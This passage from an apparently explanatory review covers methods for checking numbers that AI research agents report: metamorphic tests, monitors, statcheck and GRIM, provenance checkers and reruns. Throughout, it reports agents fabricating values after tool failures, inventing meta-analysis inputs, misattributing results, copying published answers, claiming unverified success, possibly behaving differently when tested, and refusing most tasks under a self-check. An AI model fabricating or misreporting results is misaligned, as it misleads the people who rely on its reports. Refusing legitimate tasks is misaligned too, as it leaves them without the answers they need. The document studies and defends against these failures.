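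Replacing the datasheet is a form of metamorphic test, since a change of source should change the answer or lead the agent to decline. Another experiment in the paper is closer to the secret change described above. The researchers altered the operating limit in a pressure sensor's datasheet, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the altered limit each time. It must have read the document, because it could not have recalled a limit they had just made up. The experiment covered only one claim, but any team that extracts numbers from documents could run the same test with a few edited copies.

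### Who should write and run the tests

An agent that writes its own tests knows both the relation and the answer it has to match, so even a data-dependent relation becomes a much weaker check. The agent may also build its original mistake into the test, as Claude Fable 5 did with its completion checker. Research agents verify their own work leniently, so someone else should choose the changes and judge the results.

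A different model can draft the tests, but its drafts need checking. Barker and colleagues had GPT-OSS rewrite the word problems, then screened the results with validation steps and a strict final audit. Only 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems (39%) survived, compared with at least 94% in the two simpler sets. A typical danger is that the model changes "half as many" to "5" when the new answer assumes "a fifth as many". For numerical relations, the tester can try each draft on a short script known to be correct, and any relation the script violates is wrong.

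People also make mistakes when writing tests. For one component in the datasheet study, three of the five reference values were wrong, and the researchers noticed only because the models' answers differed from those values. They later asked a second person to derive the expected answers from the datasheets without seeing the existing ones, though the instructions accidentally revealed one answer. The two sets agreed on 21 of 25 claims, and at least one of the differences was the second person's error.

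The tester should save the agent's first report and then choose a change, preferably at random. The expected result must stay out of the agent's prompts and files. Ordinary code can then compare it with the agent's new result. Both the agent's developers and a reader with the data and access to the agent can run these tests, but the reader has less reason to prefer an easy relation.

These precautions mainly address agents that guess, recall or cut corners. An agent that recognised a test could do the calculation properly there and behave differently in ordinary work, and a pass would then be weak evidence about its other reports. Testers can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by making test requests look like normal ones and by choosing which reports to test only after the agent has delivered them.

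## Do the relations catch results computed from missing or invented data?

An agent can run the right calculation and still report a false number if some of its data went missing before the calculation or if it made up the inputs. Whether a relation exposes the error depends on the step of the analysis at which the tester makes the change.

Data can go missing even when the source is complete. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a working agent's harness, the software that runs the tool calls and passes the results to the model. The harness's 6,000-character limit cut short 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. Across 742 calls with shortened results, the model received one field 4.7% of the time and another 99.3%.

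### What agents do when a tool fails

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a test environment in which tools fail in controlled ways. Agents have eight tools for operations such as reading files, querying a database, making web requests and doing arithmetic. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer, needs two to seven tool calls, and can still be solved another way if the first tool fails.

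The researchers tested four agents. Each agent tried every task three times without a fault and three times under each suitable fault from a set of nine, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the known correct answers. It counted an answer as an honest failure if the agent said it could not get the data or gave no result, and as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The fabricated category therefore includes correct sums of incomplete data as well as invented numbers.

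| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command fails | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or resource not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
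| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of its runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%), but it fabricated answers more than three times as often. Even DeepSeek fabricated answers in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

The 38.3% rate for partial data probably understates how often agents fabricate answers when they receive degraded data. Of the 324 runs in that group, 17 never triggered the fault. In another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only a single row. The agent received degraded data in the remaining 223 runs. If all the fabricated answers came from those runs, the rate among them was about 56%.

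In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the correct total was $48,750.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents seldom retried a broken tool many times before fabricating data. In 554 of 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. It had accepted the data as valid as soon as the tool returned it, which the researchers call silent ingestion.

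They also report that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs in which they retried a visibly failing call at least three times, compared with 20.7% of runs with at most one retry. This doesn't show that retrying helps, because partial data, the most dangerous fault, causes no visible failure, so runs with that fault mostly fall into the group with few retries.

A separate experiment gives better evidence about the cause because, in 27 tasks, the researchers interfered with the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned an error message saying the data was unavailable. For DeepSeek, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the error message. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error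 message does not help every model much.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found the same weakness in six models tested on 24 tasks. In some trials, Kraishan altered a tool's result without producing an error, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. The models treated the altered result as a problem in 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% when the tool reported an error. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably not responses to the fault.

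False values also spread to later steps. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, agents reused a value from a silently failed call in 42.2% of cases, but never reused an explicit error message in this way. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduced ToolMaze, found that recovery rates were 37.15% lower under silent faults than under explicit errors.

Asking agents to be careful made little difference. Kraishan told two models to check each tool result against what they expected, and detection of the silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% with partial data, where the instruction cannot help an agent that treats the rows it has as complete.

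In RetryRealistic, fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52% when the researchers removed written reasoning. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. But Kraishan counted only problems that a model mentioned in its visible text, and compared different models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with and without written reasoning.

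### Checking the answer against the rows received

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ordinary code. In an early version, a model judged whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The later version checks the final answer in four stages:

1. Grounding: code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
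2. Surfacing: if the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. Recomputing: for a total, average or count, code repeats the calculation on the rows that the agent received and rejects the answer if the results differ. This happens before any rejection for lack of grounding, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. Drift: Claude decides whether the agent has answered a different question.

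After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. Claude also advises the agent during the run, but only after a tool reports an error.

The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of all faulted runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If the monitor had no effect and all runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. A code-only version, which left out the drift stage, did not reduce fabrication with partial data, where the rate was 40.7%.

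For example, the $32,000 total passes because the code in the recomputing stage adds up the same rows the agent received and gets the same result. The calculation is correct, and nothing in the rows shows that others are missing. The advice did not help much either, because partial data produces no error message. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

### Changing the data before or after the loss

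A metamorphic test could expose the missing revenue, provided that the tester changes the data before the rows go missing. Kaynar and colleagues did not run such tests, so what follows is reasoning and not a result of their study. Suppose the file has these eight rows, with amounts chosen to match the two totals in their example:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
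| Region | East | West | East | West | East | West | East | West |
| Revenue | $9,000 | $8,500 | $7,500 | $7,000 | $5,500 | $4,750 | $3,500 | $3,000 |

The agent receives only rows 1 to 4 and reports $32,000. The tool may have a limit of four rows, return only the first half of what it finds, or always hide the same four records, perhaps because the agent's account lacks permission to read them. The next table shows the total the agent would report after each change. The required total is the total that would follow if $32,000 were correct.

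| Change | Required | Limit of four rows | First half only | Same four records hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the rows the agent has received | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Reverse the rows in the file | $32,000 | $16,750 (violation) | $16,750 (violation) | $32,000 |
| Double every amount in the file | $64,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Query East and West separately, then add | $32,000 | $48,750 (violation) | $32,000 | $32,000 |
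| Query amounts above and below $6,000 separately, then add | $32,000 | $48,750 (violation) | $27,750 (violation) | $32,000 |
| Add $100 to all eight amounts in the file | $32,800 | $32,400 (violation) | $32,400 (violation) | $32,400 (violation) |

Reordering the received rows tests only the addition, which was correct. A random shuffle of the whole file, however, can change which rows get lost. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four rows out of eight adds up to $32,000, so the shuffle would change the total and expose the row limit 69 times out of 70. But if the tool sorts the records by date before cutting them off, it will return the same four rows whatever the file's order.

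The two partition tests give different results because of the row order. East and West alternate, so the first halves of the two regions' rows together make up the first half of the file, and the parts add up to the same wrong total. Splitting by amount separates the top of the file from the bottom, so the totals don't match. With a limit of four rows, either split gives the correct total, because each part is small enough to be returned in full.

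If the tool always hides the same records, reordering and splitting don't expose the problem, and neither does any other test that only retrieves the existing records in a different way. Adding $100 to every amount exposes it because the total should rise by $800 but rises by only $400. The tester has to know that there are eight records and be able to edit them all, including the hidden ones. Someone who knows the number of records could more simply compare it with the number of rows the agent used.

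Another option is to compare the total the agent calculates from the rows with a total calculated by the database. The partial-data fault in RetryRealistic could not degrade some results, including those with one row. If a row limit applied, the database would therefore return $48,750 and expose the error. If the database also excludes the hidden records from its sum, both totals will be $32,000.

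A tool can also corrupt amounts without losing any rows, for example by multiplying every number by the same factor. The reordering, doubling and splitting tests then all pass, whichever split the tester uses, but the test that adds $100 to each record fails because the total rises by the wrong amount.

### Splitting a query to expose missing records

Database testers have used partition relations for years. In 2020, Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su introduced ternary logic partitioning, which uses the fact that a SQL condition can be true, false or, when the value it refers to is blank, unknown. For any row and condition p, exactly one of "p", "NOT p" and "p IS NULL" is therefore true. In the example in Rigger's conference slides, *finding bugs in database systems via query partitioning at oopsla 20* (2020), the tester runs one query for each of these three conditions, combines the results,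 and compares them with those of a query with no condition.

In the workers' table, 48 of the 2,000 workers have no region on record. If 400 work in the South, the three queries return 400, 1,552 and 48, which add up to 2,000. Without the third query, the tester would wrongly suspect the database.

*Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) reports that Rigger and Su found 175 faults in widely used databases, including MySQL and SQLite. Of these, 77 were logic bugs, which make a database return a wrong result without reporting an error. The article expresses the hope that somebody will repeat the work for pandas and the tidyverse, two popular sets of tools for data analysis.

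Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, applied a two-way version of this relation to agents while they work. Their system, SilentGuard, runs in the harness and checks the counts that an agent gets from an online data service. If N is the number of records the service reports, C is one condition and A is all the others, then

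N(A and C) + N(A and not C) = N(A).

Suppose a catalogue holds 150 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 60 did not. If we query for the samples that passed, the samples that did not, and all samples, the first two counts should add up to the third. This identity fails if the service ignores the quality-control condition and returns 150 for all three queries, or if it never reports more than five records and returns 5 each time. But if the service wrongly counts ten provisional passes as full passes, it returns 100, 50 and 150, which satisfy the identity even though the count of 100 is wrong.

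The researchers tested agents on 36 counting tasks with a catalogue of 400 records. When the catalogue had a silent fault, seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. With SilentGuard, which withholds any count that fails the check twice, that rate fell to 1.7%. Almost all of the wrong answers turned into statements that the count could not be determined, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%.

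When the agent was told only that a count had failed the check, 70.1% of the answers were still wrong. The models often mentioned the warning and reported the count anyway, as the agents in TrustDABench noticed conflicting evidence and still gave an answer. A short instruction allowing them to say the count could not be determined reduced the share of wrong answers to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

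Queries must be compared with each other because a plausible wrong count looks the same as a right one. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents a method that learns rules from correct tool results, for example that a price is always positive, and warns the agent when a new result breaks one. On the ToolMaze benchmark, it increased task completion under silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1%. But when Dip and colleagues tried the method on wrong counts, it raised an alarm in only 3.5% of the runs with a fault, compared with 6.2% of the runs without one.

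OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, reported a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs without SilentGuard and in none with it. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol and two sibling models run the check themselves, the rate of wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most of them.

Dip and colleagues also wrote six new types of fault after designing SilentGuard. On these faults, in a test without a model, the system reduced wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, and every remaining error came from a fault that left the identity intact. They also built a service that answers the checking queries falsely so that the sums always work out, and even the full check caught at most 2.8% of the service's wrong counts.

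Silent faults of this kind also occur outside the laboratory, and 11 of 15 public research services had at least one. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, ignored a misnamed filter in a request and reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. The researchers could test 14 of the services for row limits, and six of those returned fewer records than requested, with no error message.

For nine of these services, the researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, but a simpler check, which rejects any filter name that the service does not list, achieved 21.0% by itself, so little of the reduction is due to the partition relation. The relation is more useful for mistakes that the simpler check cannot catch, such as a typo in a filter's value. It is less reliable on real data because records may change between queries, and its two-way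 version can raise false alarms when values are blank.

### Correct code on invented inputs

A tester can design a change that affects missing rows, because those rows exist somewhere, but has fewer options when the inputs are invented. Fei and colleagues describe an agent carrying out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier trials. The trials had measured weight gain at different doses. When the agent tried to read one article, its web tool returned a message that the numbers were in tables stored as images, which the tool could not read, and that it would not make up or estimate them.

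The agent then wrote the missing group means into its code. According to its comments, it was "reconstructing" them from an assumed weight gain of about 2,800 grams in the control group. It pooled these and other figures with a standard formula and reported precise results, including a significant harmful effect at a 15% dose (p = 0.047). Fei and colleagues call this a borderline case of fabrication because some of the other inputs were real and the agent had labelled the step as a reconstruction. They still judged that the main conclusion rested on invented data.

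The measure of effect was Hedges' g, which is the difference between the treated and control means divided by their shared standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size:

g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1)).

Suppose the agent invents a treated mean of 2,900 grams and a control mean of 2,800, with a standard deviation of 200 and ten animals in each group. Then g = 100/200 × (1 − 3/71) = 0.479. Correct code satisfies every relation that a tester could derive from the formula:

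| Change to the inputs | Required g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert grams to kilograms | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Add 300 g to both means | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Swap the treated and control groups | −0.479 | −0.479 |
| Add 40 g to the treated mean | 0.670 | 0.670 |

The pooling step also passes. Reordering the trials leaves the combined effect unchanged, as it must, because that effect is an average of the trials' effects weighted by their precision.

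Suppose the real treated mean was 2,700 grams. The true g is then −0.479, so the treatment reduced weight gain. Correct code also satisfies the corresponding relations for this value. A valid relation holds for every possible input, including both the trial's measurements and the agent's invented figures, so passing does not show which figures the code used. More relations of this kind, or stricter tolerances, would not help.

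Rerunning the agent may not expose invented data, even if the new session makes up different means. If one session assumes a control mean of 2,800 grams, another assumes 3,100, and both add a benefit of 100 grams for the treatment group, they will report the same g.

Secretly altering the numbers in the article, as Ye and Lin did with a datasheet, would test only whether the agent uses numbers it can read. This agent made up numbers because it could not read them. A test that removes the numbers and requires the agent to refuse is more relevant, but the unreadable tables had already created that situation, and the agent did not refuse.

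Even then, the tester learns only that the inputs are unsupported, not what they should have been. The agent's log would contain the web tool's refusal, but not the real means. To find those, somebody has to open the images in the article, get the raw data from the trial's authors, or find another review that took its figures directly from the same tables. If none of these is possible, the analyst can rerun the pooling without the reconstructed trials to see whether the harmful effect at 15% depends on their unmeasured values.

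## What do checks against the agent's own records add?

The agent that invented group means for its meta-analysis could have satisfied every metamorphic relation, but its log still contained the web tool's refusal to supply those means. Provenance checks rely on such records. Scientists checked published numbers long before agents wrote papers, but they usually had only the paper to work from.

### Checks that need only the report

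Psychology papers often report a significance test as three numbers: a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so a program called statcheck can recalculate it. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe four steps:

1. statcheck converts the article to plain text.
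2. It finds results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001".
3. It recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. It compares the two p-values, allowing for rounding. A mismatch is an inconsistency. If it also moves the result across the usual significance threshold of 0.05, it is a gross inconsistency.

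The slope of 0.6 in the five-row table, for example, has t(3) = 2.12 and p = 0.124. If a report printed p = 0.012, statcheck would flag a gross inconsistency.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on eight journals and extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 articles. Of these articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained a gross one. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. An inconsistency does not show which of the three numbers is wrong. For example, if an author misplaces a decimal point and writes F(2,56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck reports a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is correct.

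The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, checks averages of whole numbers. If 20 people rate something from 1 to 5, their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a reported mean of 3.48 is impossible. Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology articles, and about half contained at least one impossible mean.

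With 20 ratings, only one in five two-decimal means is possible, so a mean invented at random would usually fail. The check is no help with 2,000 ratings, because the possible means are 0.0005 apart and every two-decimal mean passes. The tester also has to know exactly how many people answered. A mean of 3.48 is impossible with 20 whole-number ratings but possible with 21, if they total 73. Later checks apply the same logic to standard deviations, and the Metacheck package aims to combine many automated checks in one framework, according to *Kurate* (2026), a paper on judging scientific quality at scale.

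These tools have limits when an agent writes the paper. statcheck misses most results in tables, and in a validation study it found only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which studies how to detect fabricated tables, points out that such tools were not designed for papers that a language model may have written in full, including the tables. A model that invents a test statistic can also calculate the matching p-value.

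A misattributed number usually passes a consistency check because it agrees with the numbers reported alongside it. Suppose an agent tests a baseline and a new method, then copies the baseline's t(3) = 2.12 and p = 0.124 into the paragraph about the new method. The two numbers still agree because they come from the same test, and nothing in the paragraph shows that the test was of the baseline.

Some fabricated data contain a visible pattern, but a reviewer has to look for it. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a manuscript whose accompanying results all ended in the same decimal digit. The instructions told the agents to give a low score for any serious problem. Of 16 combinations of model and agent software in the main evaluation, only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed the pattern. The same model missed it when it ran in two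 other agent programs. Most of the agents criticised smaller flaws instead.

Each combination had one attempt, so the single success may have been partly luck, and the test did not include the newest models. A few lines of code would have found the pattern every time. If final digits were random, the chance that 20 numbers all end in the same digit would be 1 in 10¹⁹. But a match does not prove fraud, because real measurements can come in coarse steps. For example, accuracies on a ten-question test are all multiples of 10%.

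### Tracing a number to its source

A tester can find misattributed numbers only by comparing the report with the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this by hand for 256 numbers from 18 papers that agents had written for the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Labellers saw each number in context, along with the three closest matches in the agent's files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
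| Traceable | The files record this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 came from the wrong source. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated the share at 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another presented the result of a single seed as the average of three. The other six numbers had no source, but the agent did not necessarily invent them. It may have calculated some without saving them, and it had quoted others from earlier literature.

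The labels are fairly reliable. Two annotators from the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, though the first annotator had by then corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the old labels, five changed, all towards "wrong source". The true share of misattributed numbers may therefore be somewhat higher.

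The obvious automated check is to search the agent's files for the reported value. This accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because most of them really were in the files. The researchers therefore built a checker that also considers what each value describes. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. Collect the claims. The checker extracts numbers that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. For each one, it saves the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
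2. Match the value. It searches the result files and logs but ignores code, notes and the text of the paper. An entry matches if it rounds to the reported value, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
3. Score the context. The checker sets aside bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, and measures how many words each remaining entry shares with the claim.
4. Try decoys. It repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the reported one.
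5. Give a verdict. A number is *certified* if its context score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every decoy. It is *untraced* if no entry outside the bulk data matches, and *unattributed* if an entry matches but the number fails either test.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words attached to an entry, including its label and file name, the context score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

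Suppose there are ten words around the claim and six attached to the entry, and four appear in both sets. The two sets then contain 12 different words, and the score is 4/√(12 × 10) = 0.37. Including the combined number of words in the denominator stops an entry with a very long label from scoring well just because the label contains many different words.

One paper in the sample reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The value matched two entries in the files. The better match, with a score of 0.38, was 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The decoys ran from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and none scored as high, so the checker certified the number. If the files had contained thousands of entropies with similar labels, a decoy would probably have matched one of them equally well, and the match for 0.8749 would have meant little.

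Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that compresses raw sensor data. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human labels matched the checker's decisions in both cases.

### What certification is worth

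The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers that were real claims, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 were traceable. The context score is the main safeguard against misattribution. Adding it to the value search raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%.

The decoy test did not raise that share further, but it protects against invented numbers. When the researchers gave the checker deliberately false values, it certified 18.9% of them using the context score alone and 1.3% using the decoy test as well.

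However, the checker certifies only about a quarter of all claims. Of the claims it did not certify, 57% in the held-out papers and 72% in the earlier ones were traceable, so a reader who treated every uncertified number as false would usually be wrong. Often the right log entry scored slightly too low because the sentence contained several numbers, or a log line with a vague label scored higher.

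A language model can fill part of this gap. Given the same guide, context and entries as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed. The checker accepted only seven of the 53. In a comparison on 129 claims, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Of the claims that only the language model accepted, 80% were traceable. It therefore makes sense to let the checker certify what it can, use the model to sort the rest, and have a person examine the doubtful cases.

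The researchers also ran the checker on 99 papers from the benchmark. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute this gap to how well the agents' numbers can be traced, because the checker certified about half of the traceable claims in the labelled sample for both GPT-5.6-Sol and the other agents. However, they chose that sample so that about 40% of its claims were certified, which could hide a real difference. If the checker certified only a third of the traceable numbers in every agent's papers, as it did in the held-out sample overall, it could not have certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's. Some agents probably label their files in a way that makes matching easier.

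Judges that read a whole submission can disagree with the checker. GPT-6-Astra gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high integrity scores, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in them. The judge examined only a few headline figures, and those may have been correct.

Two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, also disagreed about the integrity of eight of the 30 papers that both graded. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so rerunning either one would not have exposed the disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, although with so few papers this could be chance.

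### Running the analysis again

A certified number can still be wrong. Tracing establishes that a run recorded the value, but that run may have used faulty code or incomplete data. To test the calculation, somebody has to produce the number again. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, distinguish between rerunning the original code on the same data and writing new code from the paper's description. These checks need different things from the agent:

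| Check | What the tester needs | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the number | The report, the logs and clearly labelled result files | A run recorded this value for this quantity |
| Rerun the code | The raw data, complete code, software versions, random seeds and any trained model that the code loads | This code produces this value from this data |
| Write new code | The raw data and a full description of the method | The method as described gives roughly this value |

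Agents often don't supply enough material for a rerun. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects from AutoSOTA, an automated system for machine-learning research, and could not audit 92. A dataset or trained model was unavailable in 79 cases, the code in ten and the report in three.

Reruns reproduced the reported results of 33 of the other 96 projects. Most of the 63 failures were caused by practical obstacles such as missing files and broken evaluation scripts, so the reports were not necessarily false. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but a partial rerun reached 30.66. The file that should have held a trained model was a web page, so the researchers' auditing system, ReAgent, classed the result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched". Any report on a rerun should make this distinction.

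A successful rerun can be misleading too. In eight of the 33 projects that reproduced their results, the code was inconsistent with the claims in the report. Across all 96 projects, the most common problems were code that differed substantially from the described method (ten projects) and leakage of test data or labels (seven). Rerunning the same code gives the same number, so finding these faults requires reading the code. ReAgent's code inspection caught seven of the eight projects that reproduced their results with inconsistent code, but its verdicts on both the code and the rerun were right for only 71% of projects.

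Writing new code avoids repeating the original programmer's mistakes. Kohler and colleagues had AI agents do this for 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents received the data, a description of the methods and blank copies of the results tables, but not the original code or results. For the three best agents, about 85% to 91% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as in the paper. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, produced estimates within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values for over 80% of coefficients.

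The discrepancies came mostly from papers that did not describe their methods fully, and less often from mistakes by the agents. A mismatch may therefore mean only that the report left out a step. The agent doing the check also needs monitoring, because in early trials, agents that could see the published results often copied them. The researchers then hid the results and searched the new scripts for numbers that an agent had typed in instead of calculating.

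A rerun also repeats any errors in the data it starts from. Rerunning the revenue calculation on the rows the agent saved would give the same wrong total, as the monitor's recalculation did. The tester has to fetch the table again and confirm that it is complete. Similarly, the meta-analysis script will reproduce its false result until somebody replaces the invented means.

When a reported result is the best of many runs, rerunning the analysis with the original random seed reproduces the inflated score, so the tester needs fresh seeds. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that releasing code and files does not by itself expose variation between seeds or unreported tuning. The agent also has to keep the logs of its discarded runs. Its own assurance can't replace those logs, since the survey describes an agent that claimed success on all eight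 of its tasks when none had passed verification.

Reruns can also require a lot of resources. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) has human authors declare which code produced which result and whether private data limit what others can run. A checking agent uses these declarations to find the right code and plan a run that fits its budget. If the author is an agent, its session may end before anyone asks a question, so it should save this information with the results.

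### Which checks catch which false numbers

In the table, "shown" means that an experiment supports the entry for at least one kind of task. "Argued" means that the entry follows from how the check works, but no experiment has tested it directly.

| False number | Metamorphic relations | Coherence within the report | Provenance check | Rerun from raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented result | Catch it if the right answer depends on the data in a way the agent cannot guess (argued) | Catches it only if it clashes with other numbers (argued) | Certified only 1.3% of deliberately false values (shown) | Catches it, unless the script simply prints the invented value (argued) |
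| Misattributed result | Usually miss it, because the other result satisfies them too (argued) | Usually misses it (argued) | Certified only 7 of 53 unsupported numbers, mostly misattributed ones (shown) | Catches it if the tester reruns the experiment that the report names (argued) |
| Correct calculation on incomplete data | Catch many cases if the tester splits the query or changes the source (shown for database counts) | Misses it unless the report's own counts disagree (argued) | Usually misses it (shown for totals of partial tables) | Catches it if the new copy of the data is complete (argued) |
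| Correct calculation on invented inputs | Miss it (argued) | Usually misses it (argued) | Can certify the result, so the tester must trace the inputs too (argued) | Catches it only if the tester replaces the invented inputs with real data (argued) |
| Wrong or misdescribed method | Catch some coding faults (shown) but few poor choices of method (argued) | Usually misses it (argued) | Misses it (argued) | The same code repeats the fault (shown), while new code may expose it (argued) |
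| Best of many runs | Usually miss it (argued) | Misses it if the report omits the other runs (argued) | Can certify the number, though the logs may reveal the other runs (argued) | Misses it with the original seed, but can catch it with new ones (argued) |
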